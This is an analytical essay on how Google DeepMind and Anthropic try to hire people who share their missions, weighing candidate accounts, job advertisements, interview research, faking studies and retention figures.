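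Google DeepMind has long hired separately from the rest of Google. Business Insider's *Here's what it takes to work at Google DeepMind*, from about 2016, quotes an engineer, Matthew Lai, who said most of what people read about Google's hiring didn't apply to DeepMind. According to the current guide, different teams still manage the two processes. Ahuja's *Google DeepMind Product Manager Interview Guide*, published by the coaching firm Exponent, also describes product managers' hiring as independent of Google's.

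The separation is shrinking. In April 2026, a notice on Google DeepMind's careers page said that its open roles were "transitioning to Google Careers". By July, Google was advertising DeepMind jobs under its own name. *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (Google, 2026) told applicants that Google uses AI tools to help assess them. Google's recruiters already handle all the internships.

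If Google's recruiters take over the early stages of hiring, they may say less about DeepMind's mission than its own recruiters did. An advertisement for a Google recruiter to work with DeepMind, copied on refresh.cv as *Talent Acquisition Partner, DeepMind*, lists duties such as evaluating "candidate skills and client needs".

### What candidates remember

Five older accounts mention motives, culture or AGI:

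- Research engineer, London, September 2018 (hired). In Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2019), the candidate recalls that everyone was "very interested in my motivations". They wanted to know that the candidate really wanted to work there and would put everything into the job. There was also a "behavioral screen" near the end.
- Research scientist, London, January 2020 (rejected). In Glassdoor's *Research Scientist Interview* (2020), the candidate says an interviewer asked whether she had ideological objections to working at Google, whether she believed AGI would ever be achieved, and whether it was dangerous to humans.
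- Software engineering intern, London, November 2021 (rejected). The process in Glassdoor's *Software Engineering Intern Interview* (2022) included a culture interview, and the one question the candidate recorded was "What do you think of General AI?"
- Ethics and Society intern, posted in June 2022 (hired). Glassdoor's *ETHICS AND SOCIETY INTERN Interview* (2022) describes a last round held by "the culture team to test your cultural fit".
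- Technical programme manager, August 2023 (rejected). The candidate lists a culture-fit interview on Glassdoor, but not what it covered.

The only account with a question about danger, from 2020, is a strange one. An employee referred the candidate, although she was "sceptical about the place" and mainly tempted by Google's computing resources. If employees had to vouch for people's alignment with the mission then, that requirement didn't keep her out. She also says the interviewer who asked about AGI told her there was no room for her interest in socially useful research, because "they are Google - they only want to make money!"

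She was angry when she wrote this and suspected sexism, so her description of the interviewer may be unfair. But if it is even roughly accurate, he was hardly screening for commitment to benefiting humanity when he asked about AGI. He may just have been curious, or may have wanted to know whether she would fit in with colleagues who often talked about AGI.

The purpose of the culture interview is unclear. Behbahani and colleagues advised candidates to think about how their career goals could fit within DeepMind's mission. This advice is about plans, so the interview was probably gentler than Anthropic's, which includes moral dilemmas.

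In recent accounts, interviewers ask mostly about the job. A candidate for programme management wrote on Glassdoor that most questions came from the competencies in the job advertisement's "about you" section. Another candidate, also on Glassdoor, found the interviews "very structured and routined" rather than conversational. Two research scientists who interviewed in 2026 reported coding and research questions, and one also had to say what they would like to do at the company.

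Most of these candidates didn't get an offer, and some failed at an early technical stage, so they may never have reached a conversation about values. A post by a research engineer in Zürich who accepted a job in 2026 is therefore better evidence. The engineer had to answer technical questions and say what they would do about a problem with a coworker, but the post doesn't mention the mission.

A few interviewers do get closer to it. On Glassdoor, a candidate for a design engineering job described behavioural interviews that covered ethics and "real-world impact", and a question about why they wanted to work there. Ahuja reports that recruiters ask product manager candidates, "What draws you to DeepMind?" In the final round, a software engineer may ask them how they think about AI's behaviour, reliability and users' trust. This question concerns safety in the everyday sense, so a candidate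 could answer well by explaining how to stop a chatbot from giving confident wrong answers, without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

Ahuja also found these product interviews "more fluid and unstructured" than Google's, and some candidates said interviewers didn't follow the guide they had received. So the company may keep its promise of consistent evaluation better for some jobs than for others.

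### What the advertisements ask for

Google DeepMind's careers page says the company is looking for "people who share our drive" to build new AI systems "safely and responsibly". This is much less specific than OpenAI's "Feel the AGI", and the page does not mention AGI.

The advertisements contain plenty of mission language, but most of it describes the company. ResumeGeni's *Research Engineer, Agentic Safety* (2026), from March 2026, describes it as a community committed to "solving intelligence", an old DeepMind slogan. In *Research Scientist, Information Quality*, Google DeepMind wrote that AI "could be one of humanity's most useful inventions". By June the standard text was bolder, stating that AI "will be one of humanity's most transformative inventions". The same sentence appears in Google DeepMind's advertisements for a researcher on its Gemini models and for a communications lead,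 the second of which adds that safety and ethics are "always our highest priority". Because the company uses the same text for such different jobs, it reveals little about what interviewers look for in either.

AGI comes up when the job is about it. In June, Google DeepMind advertised for a social scientist to study the political, economic and cultural effects of AGI. An interviewer for that job would soon notice if a candidate thought AGI was impossible and the work therefore pointless.

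Google's job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine-learning work, and experience with research teams. Google prefers candidates who have also trained large models or done applied safety research. OpenAI, by contrast, asks applicants for similar jobs to be excited about its mission and aligned with its Charter.

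Google's list is arguably the better guide to commitment, although it doesn't mention commitment. Anyone can write that they are excited, but someone who has already spent two years on safety research has given up the chance to do something else. But the list favours people who had the opportunity to do that research over, for example, an engineer at a bank who is worried about AI but has no such experience.

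### Recruiting when AGI was a fringe idea

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, when few researchers took the idea seriously. McDowell (2026) reports how Hassabis summarized the pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Hassabis recalls that people were confused. A magazine article excerpted by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him hesitating before he said "AGI" on stage in San Francisco in August 2010.

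Legg said in 2022 on *DeepMind*, the company's podcast, that AGI had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier, and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. He said some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind, but not whether they were hired or had changed their minds.

The best evidence of what the founders wanted is Legg's 2023 interview with TIME. He said he would often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and its possible risks, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Legg wanted to know how comfortable applicants were thinking about things beyond the state of the art, which he considered an important quality.

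This was a test of open-mindedness. An applicant who took the idea seriously and concluded that AGI was a century away could presumably have passed, while one who laughed might not have. Legg put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50%, but he didn't say applicants had to agree. His account is a recollection, and it doesn't show how much an applicant's reaction mattered compared with their research record.

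Other early accounts are mostly about talent. In *From academia to industry*, Legg describes the first team by its members' scientific backgrounds, such as neuroscience and deep learning. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) in April that he had known DeepMind would "have the field to ourselves for about four or five years" and that American companies were overlooking brilliant people in Britain. Lai, the engineer who joined by 2016, described about eight hours of interviews, including one with a founder, and mentioned only technical subjects.

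There is no good evidence that believing in AGI was a condition of joining, though candidates who met Legg probably had to be willing to discuss it. The founders may not have needed a stricter test. A researcher who joined in 2011 risked ridicule from colleagues, and few people would do that for an idea they thought was nonsense. Joining was therefore evidence that a researcher took AGI seriously, at least if they had a good university post to leave. It was weaker evidence for the overlooked people Hassabis had in mind, who had less to lose and might have joined because nobody else in London was offering such interesting work.

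Joining DeepMind became a weaker sign of enthusiasm for AGI after Google bought the company in 2014. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, quotes a former employee as saying that DeepMind "bought academia", hiring professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities. By then it was a prestigious employer, and people had good reasons to join that had nothing to do with AGI. In 2023, Legg's internal AGI community had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the staff. Many of the others may have believed in AGI without joining the community, but the figure doesn't suggest that DeepMind chose its staff for their enthusiasm about it.

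DeepMind discussed the risks of AI at length with at least one senior recruit. Lila Ibrahim interviewed for more than 50 hours in 2017 before becoming its first chief operating officer. Henshall, who profiled her for TIME in 2023, reports that the severity of the risks struck her during the process, and that she wondered whether she would be able to tuck her twin daughters in at night. She says she wouldn't have joined unless she thought the opportunities outweighed the risks.

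Much of that time was for Ibrahim's own benefit. In Masters of Scale's *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, she explains that she had no background in AI, lived in California and needed to be sure the London job was right for her. A candidate who spends 50 hours asking hard questions before accepting reveals a lot about how seriously they take the work. No company could do this for every engineer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Ibrahim was still at DeepMind, as chief AI readiness officer.

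### Two ways to look for commitment

Google DeepMind's competency interviews and Anthropic's culture interview overlap despite their different names. Anthropic also asks for past examples when it wants to hear about a moral conflict at work, and some of Google DeepMind's interviewers ask what a candidate would do in an imagined situation. The main difference is that Google DeepMind usually wants examples that show the candidate can do the job, while Anthropic wants examples that show what the candidate cares about.

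Suppose an engineer once delayed a release for a month because it exposed users' data, and got a smaller bonus as a result. A competency interview could bring this out well, because the interviewer can ask for dates, figures and the manager's response, and few candidates would dare to invent all of those. But the story will only come up if one of the criteria calls for it. If the question is about meeting deadlines, the engineer will pick another example and Google DeepMind won't learn about the delay.

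Competency interviews also can't show how people would act in situations they have never faced. Hardly anyone has had to choose between a fortune and public safety, so Anthropic asks candidates to imagine the stock falling to zero. Their answers can show whether they have thought about the conflict and resent the idea. But candidates can easily give the noble answer without meaning it, so Anthropic has to decide how far to believe them.

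Each company therefore risks a different mistake. Google DeepMind could hire a superb engineer who doesn't care what the models are for, because no interviewer asked about it. Anthropic would be more likely to notice the indifference, but it could turn away the engineer who delayed the release if that person was bad at talking about their feelings. Google DeepMind's mistake may matter less in most of its jobs, where following the safety rules is enough, than in the few where someone would have to decide whether to break those rules or stop a profitable project.

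## Can an interview tell conviction from preparation?

An interview can probably tell conviction from preparation a little better than chance, but it will do worse the more candidates know about it beforehand. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic know a good deal, and some pay to find out more. Interviewing.io sells practice interviews, and its users who got jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI spent an average of $4,600. At $170 to $550 an hour, that buys roughly 8 to 27 hours. A Bloomberg television presenter applied the average to applicants in general, but it is probably too high for them, since many people must prepare for free.

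The average leaves out everyone who paid and didn't get in, so it isn't evidence that coaching works. But candidates don't need much evidence to justify paying for it. Axios repeats an argument from Aline Lerner, interviewing.io's founder, that a few thousand dollars is worth spending for a salary that is $200,000 higher. On those figures, $4,600 of coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points. Lerner sells the coaching, but the arithmetic is right. It also holds for a candidate who cares deeply about AI safety, so hiring a coach isn't a sign of insincerity.

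Coaches prepare candidates for the culture interview as well as for coding, though much of the money presumably goes on coding practice, because some candidates book mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. Bloomberg's reporter said candidates who are used to describing how a project went don't expect so many questions about how they felt about their decisions. One mock interview would remove that surprise. Coaches also teach behaviour that an interviewer might take as a sign of sincerity, such as Kevin Landucci's tips on showing discomfort and criticising Anthropic. Once enough candidates have had that advice, such behaviour no longer distinguishes the people who would have shown it anyway.

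### Anthropic's rules on help from AI

Anthropic first ran into this problem with its application form, where it originally banned applicants from using AI. According to Burleigh, they had to tick "Yes" or "No" to the policy before answering "Why Anthropic?"

Anthropic's ban on applicants using AI relied on their honesty, so it was most likely to restrain the people whose answers the company could already trust. Anthropic dropped the ban in July 2025. In *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, Burleigh (2025) suggests three possible reasons: the ban was hard to police, lifting it would get candidates using Claude, and lifting it was only fair when Anthropic itself used Claude in hiring. Anthropic said it wants people who are good at working with AI.

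The guidance that Anthropic published that month sets different rules for each stage:

- Application. Candidates write a first draft themselves, and Claude may then polish it.
- Take-home tests. Candidates work without Claude unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.
- Preparation for interviews. Candidates may use Claude to research the company and practise their answers.
- Live interviews. Candidates get no help from AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

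The Decoder was still reporting the ban on AI in live interviews in 2026.

The rule on preparation matters most for the culture interview. Anthropic encourages candidates to ask Claude, "What does Anthropic value in candidates based on their public information?" and suggests having it write a study guide that covers AI safety concepts and typical behavioural questions. Anyone who can't afford $550 an hour can therefore practise with Claude for little or nothing. This is fairer than leaving preparation to those who can pay, but it means interviewers should expect every candidate to know roughly what the company wants to hear.

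Anthropic forbids candidates to have Claude invent experiences for them. The rule is clear for facts, such as whether someone led a project, but much less clear for values. A candidate might ask Claude what Anthropic cares about, read the answer and find that they agree with it. They may have discovered a conviction they already held, or adopted one that will last only until they get an offer, and they might not know which.

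### What research on interviews has measured

The most encouraging research is about fully structured interviews, which use fixed questions and scoring. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) re-examined decades of studies comparing candidates' scores on various hiring tests with their later job performance. Researchers express the link as a correlation, where 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

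Sackett and colleagues mainly argue that their field, themselves included, had made one statistical correction far too large. A company can observe the work only of people it hired. If it hired only high scorers, their scores are bunched together, and the correlation between scores and job performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. If a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores falls to 60% of what it was, and the correction raises the correlation by 67%. But in many studies, researchers give the test to existing staff whom the company chose in some other way. Their scores are usually almost as spread out as applicants' scores, so the correction should generally raise the correlation by less than 10%.

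"Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection" (2022) recalculated the correlations between hiring methods and job performance, and lowered most of them by .10 to .20. Structured interviews were the best predictor, ahead of cognitive ability tests. The estimate for unstructured interviews fell by .19.

That first-place ranking doesn't extend to Anthropic's culture interview, which is only partly structured. The research also measured how well people did their jobs, not whether they believed in the work. Google DeepMind's competency interviews are closer to what Sackett and colleagues studied. Anthropic could still get some of the benefit of structure by calibrating its interviewers' scores.

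Studies of person-organisation fit, the match between an individual's values and the employer's, are closer to the subject. Arthur, Bell and colleagues, in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (2006), combined the results of 46 sources:

| What fit was supposed to predict | Correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .15 | 36 correlations, 5,377 people |
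| Staying in the job | .24 | 8 correlations, 2,476 people |
| Staying in the job, counting only a match of values | .38 | 5 correlations, 942 people |
| Attitudes such as job satisfaction | .31 | 109 correlations, 108,328 people |

Fit has a correlation of .15 with performance, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people, so it is a very weak predictor of who will work well. The correlation is somewhat higher for helpful behaviour outside a person's formal duties (.22) than for the duties themselves (.10). A match of values predicts staying much more strongly, with a correlation of .38. That would be useful to an employer if it held up, but it rests on only five correlations.

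All of the performance studies measured fit among people who already had the job, who had less reason than applicants to exaggerate how well they matched the company. *Job-Fit Measures*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), describes research on using fit to screen people out as "still in its infancy". When the aim is to let applicants rule themselves out, OPM notes, employers usually give fit measures before other tests. By the time of Anthropic's culture interview, a candidate has put in weeks of work and is less likely to withdraw.

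US rules on employment tests accept job performance and length of service as outcomes that can justify a test, but Arthur and colleagues point out that the rules don't recognise attitudes such as commitment to the organisation. This matters mainly if a test rejects a protected group more often than others. The employer would then have a weak legal defence if it could show only that the people who passed felt more committed.

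### Can interviewers see a candidate's values?

Most of the research on fit measured values with questionnaires, but an interviewer has to infer them from conversation. *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions* (Cable and Judge, 1997) tested how well this works in real hiring. The study followed recruiters who visited an American university in 1994 and obtained usable data from 38 interviewers on 93 interviews. Each interviewer sorted 40 values by how characteristic they were of the organisation, then did the same for each applicant. The applicants later sorted the same values to describe themselves. Sorting made applicants rank good qualities against each other, which matters because hardly anyone will admit to lacking fairness if asked directly.

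Interviewers' perceptions of how well applicants' values matched the organization's correlated only .23 with the actual match. Cable and Judge take this as evidence that interviewers can judge values with some accuracy. The correlation was better than chance, but the actual match accounted for about 5% of the variation in interviewers' perceptions.

Interviewers' impressions still had a large effect on who got a job. None of the 28 applicants whom interviewers thought fitted "not at all" or "to almost no degree" received an offer, while four of the five who seemed to fit completely did. In the statistical model, how much an interviewer liked an applicant affected the hiring recommendation more than five times as strongly (.51) as the actual match of values did (.09). Daniela Amodei's worry about hiring on "a lot of vibes" was therefore reasonable.

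Anthropic's interviewers may do better than those recruiters. They have about an hour, training and questions meant to bring out values, whereas the recruiters were holding ordinary campus interviews. The study may also understate the recruiters' accuracy, because its measure of the "actual" match relied on students' descriptions of themselves and on recruiters' opinions of their employers, which shifted somewhat over six months. The stock question resembles the sorting task in that candidates must rank the mission against money. But Anthropic's candidates have a reason to flatter themselves, unlike the students, who were answering a confidential survey.

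### How much candidates fake

*A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2006) argues that faking depends on candidates' capacity, willingness and opportunity to fake. Anthropic's candidates seem to have plenty of all three. Coaching increases their capacity, the pay makes them willing, and a loosely scripted conversation about personal values gives them more opportunity than a fixed list of technical questions would.

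Levashina and Campion then tried to measure how common faking is. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007) reports six studies with 1,346 participants, nearly all undergraduates looking for work. They define faking broadly, as any conscious distortion meant to make a better impression, so it includes exaggerating a responsibility and leaving out a quarrel with a boss. By that standard, over 90% of candidates faked. The share who did things closer to lying ranged from 28% to 75%, depending on the behaviour and the study.

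In one study, 85 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire within a day of a real interview. About 91% had exaggerated how well they fitted the organisation, and 95% had adjusted their opinions to suit the interviewer. Most had not done so heavily, with averages between "to a little extent" and "to a moderate extent". Still, if students do this for ordinary graduate jobs, people competing for Anthropic's salaries probably do too.

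Inventing experiences noticeably helped the students get a second interview or an offer, but adjusting their opinions didn't. A typical student who invented nothing and hid nothing had an estimated 31% chance of success, compared with 77% for a similar student who had invented things "to a little extent". Levashina and Campion advise caution about these estimates, and 85 people is a small sample. It makes sense that false agreement achieved little when the interviewers were hiring on other grounds. Opinions count for more in an interview about values, so faking them might help more there.

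Interviewers seem unlikely to detect much faking. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports three experiments on ways to discourage it. None of the methods worked, and warning candidates against faking annoyed some of them. The paper also cites earlier research that found faking very hard to detect in interviews. Levashina, quoted by Purdue University, said many researchers find people "surprisingly effective" at faking attitudes. Yet about 74% of hiring managers in a 2024 survey that Burleigh cites said they could tell when an applicant had used AI.

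### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. "I would accept worthless stock for the sake of safety" is an example. A committed candidate and a mercenary one can say it equally easily, so an interviewer can't tell them apart by the words alone. An answer that hurts the speaker's chances is more believable. The candidate on Blind who admitted they wouldn't be happy about losing the money was almost certainly telling the truth. If Anthropic marks such answers down, later candidates will learn to hide the same feeling.

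A costly signal works differently. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that employers judge qualities they can't see from ones they can. For the signal to be informative, it must cost applicants who lack the hidden quality more than the job is worth to them, while remaining worthwhile for applicants who have it.

To screen out candidates who care only about money, a pledge to give money away must exceed the job's pay advantage. Suppose, hypothetically, that a job pays $1 million more than a candidate's next best offer. A candidate who cares only about money would accept the job with a $600,000 pledge but not with a $1.2 million one. A committed candidate who values the work itself at $500,000 would accept even the larger pledge, because they would still be $300,000 better off.

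The sacrifice therefore has to grow with the reward. The two-thirds pledge that Vendrov remembers from 2022 would be a weaker signal now, because an employee with the average stake of $40 million would still keep over $13 million, more than most other jobs would ever pay. A pledge that nobody can enforce is also not much better evidence of conviction than saying you care about the mission.

Turning down a higher offer is better evidence of conviction, because the candidate gives up the money immediately. But Anthropic's fixed offers are so high that few of its candidates are likely to have a higher one to turn down.

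Sacrifices are also easier for some people than others. A candidate with several million dollars in the bank can turn down money with little hardship, while a recent graduate with debts may care just as much and have nothing to give up yet. A company that relied on sacrifices as evidence of conviction would select partly for wealth.

### Do questions about the past help?

As evidence of conviction, past sacrifices have an advantage over promises made during hiring. Someone who gave up a bonus in 2021 to report a safety problem didn't do it to impress an Anthropic interviewer in 2026. An interviewer who asks what a candidate gave up for a decision is therefore looking for a sacrifice made before the candidate had a reason to fake conviction.

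Levashina and Campion tested questions of this kind in an experiment with 151 students, who had mock interviews for a course. Some students had to describe what they had done in a past situation, and others what they would do in an imagined one. Half the interview formats allowed follow-up questions. Afterwards the students reported anonymously how much they had faked, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great extent):

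| | No follow-up questions | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Imagined situation | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Students faked less when they talked about the past, as the researchers had expected, but follow-up questions unexpectedly increased faking. In informal conversations afterwards, students said they had taken follow-ups as hints about what the interviewer thought was important. Anthropic's stock question presents an imagined situation and is followed by close questioning, which is the format that produced the most faking. Its question about a moral dilemma at work is less likely to prompt faking, though persistent questioning may undo some of that benefit.

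The experiment is weaker evidence against Anthropic's interviews than it first appears. The follow-ups were stock phrases such as "Could you please elaborate?", which invite candidates to say more of whatever seems to please the interviewer. Asking whom a candidate talked to and what that person said is different, because a candidate who lies has to keep the invented details consistent. Levashina and Campion wanted more research on whether some follow-ups can clarify an answer without encouraging faking. They also excluded faked fit with an organisation, because the mock interviews involved no real one, so the results don't directly show how people fake commitment to a mission.

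Asking about the past reduced exaggeration and flattery, but it did little to stop outright invention. Students asked about their past reported almost as much invention as those asked about imagined situations (1.36 against 1.41). A candidate can also mislead an interviewer without inventing anything. Most people with ten years' experience have behaved well at least once when it went against their own interests, and a good coach will help them find that occasion and tell it well.

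Follow-up questions would be most useful if Anthropic compared the answers with what the candidate's referees remember. If a referee describes the same delayed release without prompting, including the row it caused, that is much better evidence than the candidate's account alone. Referees have reasons to be kind, but they usually haven't been coached. There is no public evidence that Anthropic checks stories from the culture interview in this way.

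### A worked example

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often its interview passes the wrong people, and Anthropic may not know either. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the errors add up.

Suppose 100 candidates reach the final round, 60 of them are committed to the mission, and the interview passes 80% of the committed candidates and 40% of the rest. Then 64 people pass, 48 of them committed and 16 not. That makes 75% of those who pass committed, compared with an expected 60% if the company hired from the finalists at random.

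Suppose coaching raises the pass rate of uncommitted candidates from 40% to 65%. Then 26 of them pass, along with the same 48 committed candidates, and the committed share of those who pass falls to about 65%. The interview's advantage over choosing at random shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5. In both cases, 12 committed candidates fail, perhaps because they were nervous or had no good story to tell.

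Changing other assumptions gives quite different results:

| Situation | Committed people who pass | Others who pass | Committed share | Committed people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 48 | 16 | 75% | 12 |
| Coaching helps only the uncommitted | 48 | 26 | 65% | 12 |
| Coaching also raises the committed pass rate to 95% | 57 | 26 | 69% | 3 |
| As in the second row, plus a reference check that passes 80% of the committed and 40% of the rest | 38 | 10 | 79% | 22 |
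| No coaching, but only 40 of the 100 finalists are committed | 32 | 24 | 57% | 8 |

If coaching also helps sincere candidates, it does less harm, and nine people whom the interview would have wrongly rejected now pass. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision to let everyone practise with Claude. Adding a reference check raises the committed share by more than coaching lowers it, as long as the check's mistakes are unrelated to the interview's, but the company then loses 22 of the 60 committed candidates. That loss is acceptable only if the company has far more good applicants than jobs.

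In this example, a change in who applies lowers the share of committed people selected more than coaching does. With only 40 committed finalists, the interview selects a group that is 57% committed even if no one is coached, a lower share than random choice gave from the original 100. Anthropic's rising share price could cause such a change in who applies.

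## Do the people hired turn out to share the mission?

Many of the people Anthropic hires seem to share its mission, but it is hard to tell how much the culture interview contributes to this. Anthropic's staff stay longer than OpenAI's, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, thinks Anthropic screens better. But Anthropic's chief executive reportedly doubts some newer employees' reasons for joining. Retention is the most precise evidence but also the least direct, since people stay in jobs for many reasons besides believing in them.

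### Who stays

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), the venture capital firm's yearly report on technology hiring. It found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles to study 2023 and 2024. People may be slow to update their profiles after leaving a job, which would raise every company's figure.

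According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the 80% retention figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller than it is today. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 staff to 300 in a single year, apparently 2023. The figure is therefore based on perhaps a hundred people, and Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is about two people. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. Still, Semafor warned in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) that small headcounts and short histories made retention at both companies difficult to assess.

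In May 2025 SignalFire attributed the 80% retention rate to autonomy, flexible work, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among developers. Two months later, in an article written with Anthropic's recruiter Nick Lewis, it put the mission first and wrote that most employees stay "because they believe in what they're building". It offered no new data. Both explanations could be right, but in the studies that Arthur and colleagues combined, fit with the employer had a correlation of only .24 with staying in a job, which leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained.

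Google DeepMind was also holding culture interviews when many of these people joined, whereas OpenAI isn't known to have held any. Three companies are too few to show whether the interviews made the difference, because almost anything else that sets OpenAI apart would fit the numbers equally well. For example, its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, which is unlikely to have encouraged people to stay.

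### Who moves where

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio with Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these people for each one it lost, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Google DeepMind's ratio was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in spring 2023.

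A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its people leave as often as anyone else's. The third column below shows what the ratios would be if each company lost 10 of every 100 staff a year and grew at the rate Zeki found:

| Company | Yearly growth in these staff since 2022 | Hires per leaver if 10 in 100 left | Hires per leaver, according to Zeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 16 | 22 |
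| OpenAI | 97% | 11 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 4 | 2 |

Growth alone would give Anthropic a much higher ratio of hires to departures than the other two. Its ratio is even higher than its growth predicts, and theirs are lower than predicted, so its people probably do leave less often. This calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover one year or one quarter. Estimates of the ratio also vary a lot. OODA Loop, a technology news site, cites a 2025 SignalFire count of 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost at Anthropic, about an eighth of Zeki's ratio.

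Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's share suggests that worry about safety was not the main reason for leaving. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash-heavy offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the chance to get shares in a company that had not yet gone public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab", and then had to build products for Google. These people may have shared DeepMind's mission when they were hired and left because the work changed.

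### Leaving on principle

Every departure lowers a company's retention figures, even when the person leaving is among its most committed employees. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Coxon presumably had the qualities the culture interview was meant to find.

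OpenAI lost Anthropic's seven founders in much the same way. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a part. OpenAI had evidently hired people who cared about its mission. Its problem was keeping them, which a better interview might have made harder.

Vendrov became disillusioned at Anthropic within weeks of joining in late 2022. He had expected to help decide how the company would use its models for good, but found that most of the decisions had already been made. Anthropic was pursuing "boring use cases", such as automating customer support, to pay for bigger models and more research. His gut feeling was that "we're not doing what matters". He has since left, and a retention rate would not distinguish him from someone who left for a bigger salary.

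### What people inside have noticed

The most favourable judgement of Anthropic's screening comes from Brundage, who said in August 2026 that it does "a decent job", while OpenAI has hired many "mission-ignorant" people. His opinion deserves some weight because he used to work at OpenAI and was praising its competitor, but he saw Anthropic only from outside. OpenAI's research and engineering staff have also roughly doubled every year, so most of them probably joined after he left. "Mission-ignorant" is a milder charge than it may sound, since someone who has never thought about the Charter can still read it and agree with it.

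Vendrov's best evidence is a conversation over lunch. Someone said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Vendrov's teammate wasn't so sure and said some of them were there because they thought the technology was "really cool". There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and they talked about something else.

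The exchange shows that even when the office had about forty people, some had joined for reasons other than fear of AI. The awkwardness suggests that the first speaker's view was the normal one, or at least the one people felt they could assume others shared. But the story relies on one man's memory of a few sentences spoken four years earlier.

By 2026 the shared beliefs seem to have been more about Anthropic itself. The Washington Post, as quoted on Slashdot, interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, including a former employee who left that year. The former employee described a widespread attitude that staff would "put on our capes" and be the responsible ones, and that it was therefore responsible for Anthropic to gain power. That is belief in the company's strategy, and it sounds strong, but so few interviews can't establish how many of the company's 5,300 people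 hold it.

A confidential survey of staff could show whether the people hired share the mission. OpenAI's former yearly vote on when AGI would arrive came fairly close to such a survey, but it was about timing, and a person can expect AGI in ten years without caring who benefits. Google DeepMind's internal AGI community, which had about 600 members in 2023, is an even rougher guide because people could join out of curiosity.

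Even a good survey of current employees would not show when they acquired their beliefs. Dario Amodei's fortnightly talks may have supplied some of them. Vendrov recalls finding his colleagues' arguments "very persuasive" even while he felt that the work was wrong, and blaming himself for not having better ones. People who join with no opinion about AI risk may well have one after a year of such talks and arguments, and readers of the survey would then credit the interview with selecting for beliefs that formed after hiring.

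The evidence from the other two companies is more limited, but it suggests that they also hire some people with similar convictions. In 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Anthropic in a court filing, according to Kevin Meyer's blog post *Mission as Management*. Hundreds signed an open letter urging their executives to take the same position, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over its deal with the Pentagon. If this is right, a company doesn't need an interview like Anthropic's to hire people willing to oppose it on principle. The signatories were volunteers from large workforces, so their views are weak evidence of what their colleagues believe.

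### Amodei's doubts

The report that Amodei worries about newer employees is weakly sourced. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (3 August 2026), an unnamed source said he had expressed concern about people coming for the money rather than the mission. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reported similar doubts, again from one unnamed source, who could be the same person.

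The report is still plausible. Amodei had said in Fortune that everyone at Anthropic trusted their colleagues' reasons for being there, but he could have been thinking only of the people he knew. Nolan also spoke to three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

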